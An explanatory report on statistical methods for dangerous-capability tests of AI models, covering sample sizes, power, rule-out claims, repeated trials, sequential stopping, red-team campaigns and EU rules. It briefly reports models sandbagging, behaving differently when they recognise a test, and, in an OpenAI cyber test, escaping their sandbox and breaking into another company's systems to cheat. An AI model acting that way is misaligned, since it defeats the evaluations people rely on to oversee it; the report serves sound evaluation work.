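# Minimum sample sizes and detectable effects for dangerous-capability tests of AI models

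## What would a minimum sample size rule for dangerous-capability tests govern?

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model can carry out, or help a person carry out, tasks that could cause severe harm. The usual subjects are biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Developers run many of these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and outside specialists run others. A minimum sample size rule would set the minimum amount of evidence such a test must produce before a developer or regulator may rely on the result.

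Test results matter because developers have tied safeguards to them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a law or company policy requires stronger protection. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known type of weapon. It crosses the upper one, CB-2, if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists now needed to develop a novel weapon. In the safety report released with Claude Mythos 5.1, called a system card, Anthropic conceded that nobody can say with full confidence whether a model crosses CB-1, and applied the CB-1 safeguards anyway. It concluded that the model does not cross CB-2.

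The link between test results and decisions is looser than the word "threshold" suggests. Anthropic weighs automated tests, studies with human participants and the ratings of invited experts before making a judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card for the next model, agreed that the new model had not reached CB-2, but complained that the scores had risen again and that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have triggered the threshold. A sample size rule would improve the evidence for such a judgement, but would not replace the judgement unless the rule also tied a decision to a number.

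### The three forms of test

The cheapest form of test is a fixed set of questions. The model answers them, and software, often a second model, grades the answers. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes images in its questions. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on it, while human experts averaged 0.221.

Agent tasks take longer. The evaluator places the model in a simulated or sealed-off computing environment, gives it tools, and scores what it has produced at the end. In a cyber test, the model might have to break into a mock network. In a biological test that Anthropic ran with Dyno Therapeutics, the model received a set of RNA sequences with measured scores and had two hours of tool use to predict the scores of other sequences and design better ones. Dyno had previously given the same task to 57 people from the field.

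In a human uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare how well the groups do. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that such studies increasingly inform decisions about AI. The results depend heavily on the task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes one study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial it describes, with 153 participants, access to models had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-step work.

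So "sample size" can mean the number of questions, long computer tasks, or human volunteers, depending on the test. A minimum of 200 would be modest for a question set but would exceed the size of the 153-person laboratory trial just described.

### The vocabulary

Suppose a developer puts 40 questions about laboratory troubleshooting to a model and lets the model attempt each one five times. Each question is an item. Each of the 200 attempts is a trial. In Anthropic's RNA test there was one item, the design task, and each model made eight trials at it. (Confusingly, a human uplift trial is a whole experiment; the trials inside it, in the narrow sense, are the individual participants' attempts.)

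A false negative is a test result that misses a capability the model has. In the example, the model might be able to coach a novice through most laboratory problems but score below the pass mark because the 40 questions happen to cover its weak areas. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when the effect is real. If the developer wrote many fresh sets of 40 questions and eight in ten sets detected the model's ability, the power would be 80 percent.

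The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a test of a given size detects with a stated probability, usually 80 percent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating AI coding systems, explains it as the power calculation in reverse, where the evaluator starts with a fixed number of items and works out the smallest difference they could reliably show. Forty questions will usually separate a model that answers 80 percent correctly from one that answers 50 percent, but usually not from one that answers 70 percent.

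The smallest effect of concern is the smallest increase in dangerous ability that would change a safety decision. Somebody has to choose it, because no calculation yields it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fivefold improvement in people's performance on a harmful task. If officials settled on fivefold, a trial that could only detect improvements of tenfold or more would be too small, however many participants it had. Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that these studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a model that pushes an attacker past a catastrophic threshold is worse than raising a false alarm.

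### Three claims that need different amounts of data

The most direct conclusion a developer can draw is a rule-out claim, which states that the model's ability lies below a given threshold. The amount of data needed depends on the threshold. A fairly short test may be enough if a worrying model would solve most of the items and the tested model solves almost none, but the test has to be long if even a rare success would be alarming. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that excluding a harm rate of 1% with less than a 5% chance of error takes 299 prompts without a single harmful answer.

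Developers also claim that a model is no more capable than the last one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 relies partly on this reasoning. It reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the chemical and biological tests and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Two models released within months of each other may be close in ability, and small differences between noisy scores are hard to measure. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, Claude Opus 5 led Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 in the older version of the test software, but trails by 0.55 to 0.59 in the updated version. Anthropic does not regard the changes as meaningful, which seems right, but then the test cannot rank the two models. It can still distinguish both models from the experts' average, because all four scores are more than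 double that average.

A comparison with the previous model is also subject to any doubt about the verdict on that model. And several releases in a row could each be indistinguishable from the one before, even though the last is clearly stronger than the first.

The claim that a model does not help people much is about human performance, so testing it requires human participants, who differ in skill, patience and experience with AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an earlier eight-person laboratory study that reported no evidence of uplift. A study that small could easily miss a benefit that would have shown up with eighty people, so failing to find an effect is not enough to support the claim. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude every effect larger than a limit the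 researchers fixed beforehand.

### Three rules a regulator could write

A rule could set a minimum number of items. For example, a regulator might reject any rule-out claim based on a biological question set below a certain length. Such a rule is easy to check, although someone would have to specify which items count. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of governments that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union), suggests as a starting point that evaluators use 70 to 80 percent of their items to tune prompts and settings and keep the rest for the final result. With a 50-item set, the published score would then be based on 10 to 15 items.

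A rule could instead set a minimum number of trials, meaning the model's repeated attempts at each item or, in a human study, the number of participants. Repeated attempts reduce the random variation in a model's score. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recounts a worked example from 2024 in which sampling more responses per question cut the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 percent to 7.5 percent. However, repeated attempts don't broaden the range of tasks tested, so a thousand attempts at one RNA design task would provide evidence about only that task.

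The remaining option is to require a detectable effect. The evaluator would choose the number of items and trials, but would have to state, before seeing any results, the smallest effect the test could detect and show that it was small enough for the decision at hand. This is a form of preregistration, which means recording the hypotheses, sample size and decision rule before the results are in. It prevents a developer from seeing the observed difference and then deciding that a difference of that size was never a concern. The International Network's guidance partly supports this approach but does not require it. It advises evaluators to use a power analysis "where possible" to choose the number of items, and to balance the number of trials against the budget, but it sets no minimum for either.

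The reason for any of these rules is that developers usually choose the size of their own tests. A small test rarely proves that a model has crossed a threshold, so a developer that would prefer not to add safeguards has little incentive to run a larger one. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a proposal for European standards on testing general-purpose AI, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) warned that without statistical power "meaningful capabilities may go undetected", and listed sample size and power among the things a standard could specify.

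### Chance error and other error

All of these rules address chance error, the luck of which questions, attempts or people ended up in the test. In Anthropic's expert review of Mythos 5.1, for example, two of the chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but objected that the decision relied so heavily on what may have been fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemistry. A larger panel would help, because with so few experts, a different third reviewer could have changed the overall impression.

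A larger sample would make a score more precise, but it would not help if the tasks were wrong. In one Anthropic test covering ten pathogens, the model must design DNA fragments that evade the screening systems of DNA synthesis companies. The automatic grading may reject some approaches that would work and pass some that would not yield a functioning virus, and extending the test to a hundred pathogens would not correct this. Anthropic now doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs are biologically viable, and intends to drop the test.

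Weak elicitation causes a different failure. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time that an evaluator uses to bring out a model's full ability, and a model that gets too little of it will look less capable than it is. The outside reviewers raised this concern about the RNA task, estimating that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. The model was allowed one million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), which would cost about $50. Whether a larger allowance would have raised the score is unknown, and running eighty attempts instead of eight with the same allowance would not answer that question. The reviewers asked Anthropic to publish results at several levels of computing time.

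Models can also distort their own tests. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Models did the opposite in a cybersecurity test that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. According to CSIS, they escaped their isolated environment, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat.

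In human uplift trials, too, a larger sample does not fix every fault. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats low statistical power as one of many threats, separate from faults in the outcome measure or in the comparison between groups. For example, members of the group that is supposed to work without AI may use a chatbot on their phones. That shrinks the difference between the groups, and recruiting more participants does not restore it.

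## How many items or trials does it take to rule out a dangerous capability?

Suppose the model now gets one attempt at each of the 40 laboratory questions and solves 16, or 40 percent. The developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards once a model can solve half of all questions of this kind. That threshold covers every such question experts might have written, and the developer has tried only 40 of them, so a score below half does not by itself show that the model is below the threshold.

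### Sixteen out of forty

The exact 95 percent confidence interval for 16 successes in 40 items runs from about 25 to 57 percent. The upper end is the true success rate at which a score of 16 or less would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which a score of 16 or more would be equally rare. The interval includes the 50 percent threshold, so the developer has not ruled it out.

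A rule-out claim depends only on the upper end of the interval, so the developer could reasonably put the whole 5 percent allowance for error there. That gives an upper confidence bound, the highest success rate compatible with the observed results at a stated confidence level. For 16 out of 40 it is about 54 percent, which is still above the threshold. A model exactly at the threshold would score 16 or less about 13 percent of the time. The developer would need a score of 14 or less to bring that chance under 5 percent.

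Now suppose the model's true rate is 40 percent, the same as its score. It would score 14 or less on only about 32 percent of such tests, so the results would be inconclusive about two thirds of the time even though the model is acceptable. The true rate would have to be about 30 percent for the test to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the model is below the threshold. The minimum detectable effect is therefore about 20 percentage points below the threshold.

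The 5 percent error rate limits false negatives here, not false positives as in a typical drug trial, because the calculation starts by assuming that the model is dangerous. Power is the chance of clearing a model that really is below the threshold. Low power mostly hurts the developer, who may have to add safeguards the model does not need, but this holds only if nobody counts an unclear result as a pass. If the developer passes any model that scores under 50 percent, the small sample hurts the public instead, because a model with a true rate of 55 percent would pass about one time in five.

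The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a formula for planning a test like this one. In NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of its statistics handbook, the setting is a factory manager checking a defect rate, but the arithmetic carries over. Write p₀ for the threshold and p₁ for the model's true rate. With a 5 percent one-sided error rate and 80 percent power, the number of items is

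n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5 percent and the 80 percent. The handbook also recommends adding 1/(p₀ − p₁) items, because the formula treats scores as continuous when they actually move in whole steps. The results for a threshold of 50 percent are as follows.

| Model's true success rate | Items needed (approx.) | With the correction |
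|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37 | 42 |
| 40% | 153 | 163 |
| 45% | 617 | 637 |
| 48% | 3,860 | 3,910 |

Halving the distance between a model's true success rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of items needed to tell them apart. It is therefore hard to set one minimum for all tests, since nobody knows the true rate beforehand. If the model almost never succeeds at the task, a very small test is enough. With a threshold of 50 percent, five failures in a row rule out a rate that high, because a model at the threshold would fail all five items only 3 percent of the time. No test of practical size will clear a model whose true rate is 49 percent, though such a model is effectively at the threshold anyway.

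Developers also make several rule-out claims at once, about different weapons or different stages of an attack, and each claim adds another chance of a false negative. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treats the rule-out claim as a one-sided test like the one worked through here and includes corrections for testing many capabilities together. The simplest correction divides the allowed error by the number of claims. With ten claims, the allowed error for each falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and the number of items needed for each claim in the example rises from 153 to about 290. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too little statistical power at the thresholds their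 policy claims implied.

### When one success in a thousand matters

A 50 percent threshold is much less suitable for an attack that can be retried cheaply than it might be for a set of exam questions. If an agent breaks into a certain kind of network once in 1,000 tries on average, an attacker who runs it 1,000 times has about a 63 percent chance of getting in at least once.

When successes are rare, the usual result is zero. A model with true success rate p fails n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper confidence bound, which is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. For 40 attempts without a success, the exact bound is 7.2 percent and the rule of three gives 7.5 percent. Zero correct answers on the 40 laboratory questions therefore easily excludes a 50 percent success rate,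 but the model could still solve one such question in fifteen.

Kaur uses the same formula to calculate the chance that a model with a real problem produces no harmful output during testing. The number of prompts needed rises from 299 at a true rate of 1 percent to 2,995 at 0.1 percent and 29,956 at 0.01 percent. The table shows the chances Kaur calculated, plus a column for 40 trials based on the same formula.

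| True success rate | 40 trials | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66.9% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 96.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 99.6% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The 520-trial column matches AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, and 2,100 is the size of the largest of the eight suites Kaur reviewed. These sets are quite informative about a harm that appears once in a hundred prompts. But if the harm appears only once in ten thousand, an evaluator should expect a clean result whether or not the model has the problem.

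The minimum of 299 trials is enough only if the model never succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the 1 percent the developer wants to exclude, would still succeed at least once in 299 trials about a quarter of the time. A plan that allows one success needs 473 trials.

Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose an official is undecided between a worrying rate and a rate half as high. Shifting the odds tenfold towards the lower rate takes 458 clean trials if the worrying rate is 1 percent, and 46,049 if it is 0.01 percent. If the worrying rate is below about 1.4 successes per 100,000 trials, even 100,000 clean trials would not shift the odds twofold. Kaur does not claim that the rates for biological or chemical capabilities are this low, since nobody has measured them. But if one is, Kaur argues, evaluators should stop asking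 for larger question sets and look for another kind of evidence.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

A developer who claims that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one needs a different formula, because both scores now carry error. The standard reference is Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, written at Anthropic. For a 5 percent two-sided error rate and 80 percent power, the number of independent questions is

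n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference in average score that the developer wants to detect. ω² measures how much the gap between the two models varies from question to question, as it does when one model is better at some topics and worse at others. σ²_A and σ²_B measure how much each model's score varies when it answers the same question repeatedly, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of attempts each model makes at each question. In Miller's example, with perfectly consistent models and plausible values for the other terms, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes about 969 questions.

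The formula assumes that both models answer the same questions and that the analyst compares them question by question. Hard questions tend to be hard for every model, and this pairing cancels out the shared difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows the benefit on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems and the analyst treats their scores as unrelated, the scores must differ by 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

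Even with pairing, comparing the rates of rare events takes large samples. Kaur calculates that detecting a halving of the harm rate, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, takes about 3,679 prompts for each model, more than twelve times the 299 needed to exclude a 1 percent rate for a single model. AdvBench has only a 22.6 percent chance of detecting such a change. A finding of "no significant increase over the previous model" from a test that size would therefore give a regulator little assurance that the harm rate had not risen.

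### Ten attempts at the same question

Repeating each question is the easiest way to make a test look larger. The developer could run each of the 40 laboratory questions ten times and report 400 trials with 160 successes. If these were 400 independent items, the interval would shrink to about 35 to 45 percent and safely exclude the 50 percent threshold.

Whether the 400 attempts can be counted as 400 items depends on where the successes fall. If the model solves the same 16 questions on all ten attempts and fails the other 24 every time, the repetitions add no information, and the correct interval is still 25 to 57 percent. If the model instead has a 40 percent chance of solving each question on every attempt, the original 16 successes were due to chance, and ten attempts at each of 40 questions are as good as 400 items. Real tests fall between these extremes.

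In Miller's formula, increasing K, the number of attempts at each question, shrinks σ² but not ω². Miller's worked example, retold in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, uses 198 questions, and making ten attempts at each instead of one cuts the detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With the same values, even unlimited attempts could not reduce it below about 6.6 points. For a 40-question test, the same assumptions give a detectable difference of about 30 points with one attempt at each question, 17 with ten, and never less than about 15. Most of the improvement comes from the first few repetitions. Miller warns against lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary, as a shortcut. Doing so can turn inconsistency within questions into differences between questions, which repetition cannot remove.

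The benefit of repetition varies in practice. Wang compared many pairs of models across many tests and found that inconsistency in the answers usually contributed more error to a paired comparison than the choice of questions did. This is encouraging for developers with few items, but the finding is about comparisons between models, where pairing has already removed most of the effect of question difficulty. A rule-out claim compares one model with a fixed threshold, so pairing can't remove that effect.

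The disagreement over repetition is partly about what a score means. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). Benchmark accuracy is a model's average success on the fixed set of questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is its average success over the wider population of similar questions from which the test might have come. With enough attempts at the same questions, an evaluator can measure benchmark accuracy to any desired precision. Repeated attempts reduce uncertainty about generalized accuracy only up to a point, and reducing it further requires new questions. NIST notes that two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

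Rule-out claims nearly always concern generalized accuracy, meaning the model's accuracy on all the questions an attacker might ask, not just the 40 on the test. There are exceptions, such as when the items are the actual steps of one known attack and no others matter, but a developer who relies on an exception should have to say so.

Tests with the same average score can differ in how much results vary between attempts at the same question and how much they vary between questions. A set of models scored roughly 83 percent on both "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. According to NIST, the models were more consistent on each table question, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next. Penguins in a Table would therefore benefit more from extra questions, and less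 from extra attempts at each question, than Formal Fallacies would. An evaluator can estimate this split from a pilot run with several attempts per item, and a rule about sample size could require this estimate. Keller and colleagues recommend a family of statistical models that estimate question difficulty and model ability together. These often give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but require more assumptions about the data.

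Published results do not always make clear which kind of uncertainty they describe. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents with 100 tasks and five runs of each, reports a headline interval that reflects how much a score might move on a different but equally reasonable set of tasks. It also reports a separate run-to-run interval, because two other coding tests report theirs that way. A reader who saw only a run-to-run interval in a safety report could easily think it showed how precise the test was, when it showed how consistently the model performed.

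### Forty questions from eight scenarios

So far we have treated the 40 questions as independent, but experts seldom write independent questions. They might invent eight laboratory scenarios and write five questions about each, and a model that understands a scenario will tend to get several of its questions right.

The standard correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per scenario and ρ measures how alike the results are within a scenario, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would carry as much information. Even weak similarity reduces the effective sample size substantially when the groups are large. In Kaur's example, groups of 25 with a ρ of 0.1 leave a test with about 29 percent of its nominal size.

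The value of ρ varies widely between tests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it from pilot results on two large collections of problems, then drew many small tests from each to measure how much the scores varied. One collection, GSM-Symbolic, contains school mathematics problems made by changing the details in a template. Scores on 100-problem tests had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. ρ was about 0.74, so variants of a template were close to being the same question. The other collection, SWE-bench Verified, contains software repair tasks from 12 code repositories and had a typical ρ of about 0.037. Its scores were about as precise with 40 tasks from two repositories as with 26 tasks chosen at random.

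These two values give very different results for the laboratory test. Its 40 items are worth about 10 independent ones if questions within a scenario resemble each other as much as variants of a template do, and about 35 if they are only as similar as tasks from the same repository. Clearing a model with a true rate of 40 percent, which takes 153 independent items, would take roughly 600 in the first case and 175 in the second. A regulator who counts items without asking where they came from could therefore overestimate the effective sample size by a factor of four, and a developer under pressure to reach a minimum could do so much more cheaply by rewording old questions than by writing new ones.

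An evaluator can estimate ρ before running a new model. Qiu used the results of ten earlier systems on SWE-bench Verified to predict how much concentrating the tasks in fewer repositories would widen the error for a typical other system. The predictions came within 3 percent of the measured value when the tasks came from at least two repositories, and predictions from only three earlier systems were nearly as accurate. Waiting to estimate the error until after the run works badly when there are few groups. A common method that resamples whole repositories produced nominal 95 percent intervals that contained the true score only 53 percent of the time with two repositories, and never with one.

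A report can mix up repeated attempts and similar items. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic gave the model 328 harmful prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Those figures support an interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the share of prompts that could produce such a response. Readers can't calculate the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful, which is closer to what a user would encounter, because the card gave no count of harmful responses.

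### Error bars for small tests

Many reports calculate a confidence interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed score and n is the number of items or trials. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. For a score of 16 out of 40, it gives an interval of 25 to 55 percent, close to the exact method's 25 to 57 percent.

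The standard formula gives badly wrong intervals near zero, where a developer hopes a dangerous-capability score will be. If the model solves none of the 40 questions, p is zero, the expression under the root is zero, and the interval runs from 0 to 0 percent, as if 40 failures proved that success is impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several methods on 80,000 simulated datasets with known success rates and between 3 and 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, the standard formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed results, also contained the true rate too rarely.

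Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which adjusts the standard formula for small samples and gives about 26 to 55 percent for the laboratory test. They consider the exact method too cautious because its intervals are usually wider than necessary. For a rule-out claim, that caution seems worthwhile because it guards against the more serious mistake of ruling out a capability the model has. The planning formulas from NIST and Miller use the same bell-curve approximation, which is good enough for deciding roughly how many items to write, but the developer should report the final result with a method that still works when successes are few.

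Statistics are also hardly worth calculating below a certain number of items. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, examined tests with fewer than 100 items and built a software package that does not report statistics for fewer than 15. Arawjo worries more about automatic grading. When a second model grades the answers, its errors can be biased in one direction, and adding items then gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. In one demonstration, a grading model that agreed substantially with human raters still produced a highly significant but false finding. The remedy is to have people grade at least 15 of the answers too, and use the differences between their grades and the model's to correct the score.

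### Stopping early

In a sequential test, the evaluator can check the results after every item and stop once the evidence is strong enough, as defined by a rule written in advance. A test with a fixed number of items continues even after the outcome is obvious.

The most common version compares two possible success rates, such as 50 percent and 40 percent. The evaluator starts with a ratio of 1. Failures are more likely if the true rate is 40 percent, so the evaluator multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, after each failure and by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, after each success. If the ratio reaches 16, the evaluator concludes that the model is below the threshold. If it falls to 0.21, the evaluator stops without clearing the model. These limits come from the same 5 percent error rate and 80 percent power as before. After 16 successes and 24 failures, the ratio is about 2.2, so the test continues.

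This procedure would need an average of about 95 items instead of 153 for a model with a true rate of 40 percent, and about 66 for a model at the threshold. The first saving is 38 percent, in line with the reduction of up to 40 percent that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report when the capability is absent. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for checking whether an update has made an AI agent worse, gives an example with larger savings. A fixed test takes about 109 trials to detect a fall in the pass rate from 90 to 80 percent, while a sequential test averages 52 if the agent hasn't changed and 34 if it has got worse.

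These are averages, and an unlucky run can last longer than the fixed test would have. The evaluator therefore needs a full supply of items, even if most runs will not use them all. Sequential testing saves computing time and keeps some secret questions unseen, but it saves less of the work of writing questions. The evaluator must also present the items in random order, or an easy batch at the start could decide the result too soon.

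Stopping early is only sound if the evaluator chose the stopping rule beforehand. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on driving systems, describes an abuse called optional stopping, where testers extend an ordinary test because it has not yet given a significant result. If a model scored 16 out of 40 and its developer then wrote 40 more questions and checked the total against the usual 5 percent cutoff, a dangerous model would get a second chance to pass by luck. The chance of a false negative would then exceed 5 percent.

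*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a sequential rule for deciding when testers have seen enough different kinds of failure to stop. After each test, the evaluator updates an upper bound on the probability that the next input will reveal a new kind of unsafe failure, and stops when the bound drops below a limit chosen in advance. The guarantee applies to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests, so it would be weak protection against an attacker who deliberately looks for unusual inputs.

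### Better trials instead of more trials

The ratio of 2.2 in the sequential test means that a result of 16 out of 40 is 2.2 times as likely if the true rate is 40 percent as it is if the rate is 50 percent. That is weak evidence to get from 40 expert-written questions. Kaur proposes using trials that separate a capable model from an incapable one more sharply.

Suppose a team of specialists spends a week trying to get a model to design a complete attack. The team would succeed 90 percent of the time with a model that has the capability, and wrongly report success 10 percent of the time with one that lacks it. A failure is then nine times as likely with the incapable model (0.9 / 0.1). Kaur calculates that about 4,400 ordinary prompts would provide as much evidence when the two rates being compared are 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent. The 90 and 10 percent figures are illustrative, and nobody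 has established them for a real team.

A high success rate does not by itself make a team's failures informative. If the specialists reported success against 90 percent of capable models and 85 percent of incapable ones, five failed campaigns would provide less evidence than one failed campaign by the first team. If the two rates were equal, a failure would provide no evidence. This is why Kaur objects to judging red teams, the people who try to provoke harmful behaviour, by how often their attacks succeed.

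The developer also cannot multiply the evidence by counting every prompt as a trial. A specialist who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run one trial. If the approach rests on a wrong guess about what the model knows, all hundred messages may fail for the same reason. A second independent trial would require starting again with a different specialist, or at least without anything carried over from the first attempt. By the formula for zero successes, five failed campaigns exclude only success rates above about 45 percent. How strongly those failures suggest that the model lacks the capability therefore depends on how often such campaigns succeed against a model that has it.

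To measure how often a procedure detects a capability, the evaluator has to try it on a positive control, a model known to have that capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often the procedure succeeds against them. The control also needs a decent sample. If a team succeeds in nine of ten campaigns against the reference model, the exact 95 percent interval for its success rate runs from about 55 to nearly 100 percent. If the true rate is 55 percent and the rate of false reports is the same 10 percent, one failed campaign against the new model lowers the odds that it has the capability by a factor of about two, instead of the nine calculated from a 90 percent success rate.

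Controls also catch broken tests, at much less expense. For example, *Doc2Harness* (2026), which tests the software that surrounds coding agents, checks that the agent's file-reading tool cannot open a file outside the permitted folder. This check would also pass if the file were missing, so the evaluators confirm that the file exists by opening it another way. If they can't open it, they count the check as failed regardless of its result. Similarly, a cyber test could run a script that carries out the known solution before the model's attempt, since a score of zero means little if a server was down.

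For the most advanced capabilities, there may be no suitable reference model. If no existing system can replace a world-leading weapons specialist, nobody can measure how reliably a procedure would detect one that could. A developer might fine-tune a model on the answers to serve as the reference, but those answers may be easier to elicit than answers a model worked out itself and conceals. Kaur also points out that if the new model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a success rate measured on the reference model makes a failed campaign look more reassuring than it is.

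### Agents that fail at every milestone

Long agent tasks often produce no complete successes. Evaluators can learn more by dividing the task into milestones, placing the agent in a prepared state at the start of each, and recording whether it gets through. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what it implies about an attacker who can keep trying when every attempt at the milestones fails.

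The number of attempts needed depends on whether a failure erases the agent's progress. Suppose an agent must pass four milestones, has the same small probability p of passing each one on any attempt, and can make B attempts in total. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is roughly B × p⁴. If it keeps its progress, the four successes can come anywhere in the B attempts, and the chance is roughly (B × p)⁴/24, which grows much faster as B increases.

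Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to a published record from 2024, in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models each failed ten runs at each of four milestones, or 40 runs per model. They calculated how many attempts an agent could make while still leaving 97.5 percent confidence that its chance of finishing was at most 1 percent. If failures send the agent back to the start, an ordinary proof supports 169 attempts and a computer-assisted proof supports 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the same 40 failures support only 10 attempts.

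The second case seems closer to many cyberattacks. A stolen password usually still works after the next step has failed, and an intruder who has reached one machine can often try several ways to reach another. The amount of testing needed then becomes impractical. To show that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finishing a four-milestone task over a million attempts, evaluators would need about 1,200 failures and no successes if each failure wipes out all progress, but about 16 million if progress is kept.

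Even these figures depend on assumptions that the tests do not check. The agent must not find a route around a milestone, and its chance of success from a prepared starting point must be at least as high as from any position it reaches on its own. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which milestone-based estimates were lower than the agents' actual success rates on whole tasks. They also show that the estimate can be too low if one hidden factor decides every step. Suppose an agent understands one system in ten, and passes both milestones of a two-step task when it understands the system and neither when it doesn't. A tester who starts it afresh at each milestone will measure a success rate of 10 percent at both. Multiplying the two gives a 1 percent chance of finishing the task, when the true chance is 10 percent.

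## What do laws, standards and company policies require now?

Testing a model on only 40 questions would not automatically break the most detailed rules on dangerous-capability testing now in force, which are in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code was published in July 2025 as one way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its relevant chapter, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only the most advanced models, and the independent experts who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, and xAI signed this chapter. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show some other way that it meets its legal obligations under the Act.

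### "Large enough sample sizes"

Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must carry out a full risk assessment, and the tests in that assessment must have "high scientific and technical rigour". Under the Code, rigour means that the results are accurate within the test (internal validity), are a usable guide to the model's behaviour outside it (external validity), and can be reproduced by other people. Sample size comes under internal validity, which the glossary defines as results being "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free from methodological shortcomings.

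The glossary then gives examples of ways to demonstrate internal validity, starting with "large enough sample sizes" and measuring statistical significance and statistical power. Other examples include keeping test data out of training, rerunning tests under different conditions and reading the transcripts closely. A developer does not have to supply every item, because these are examples and the glossary allows for differences in evidence between risks and methods.

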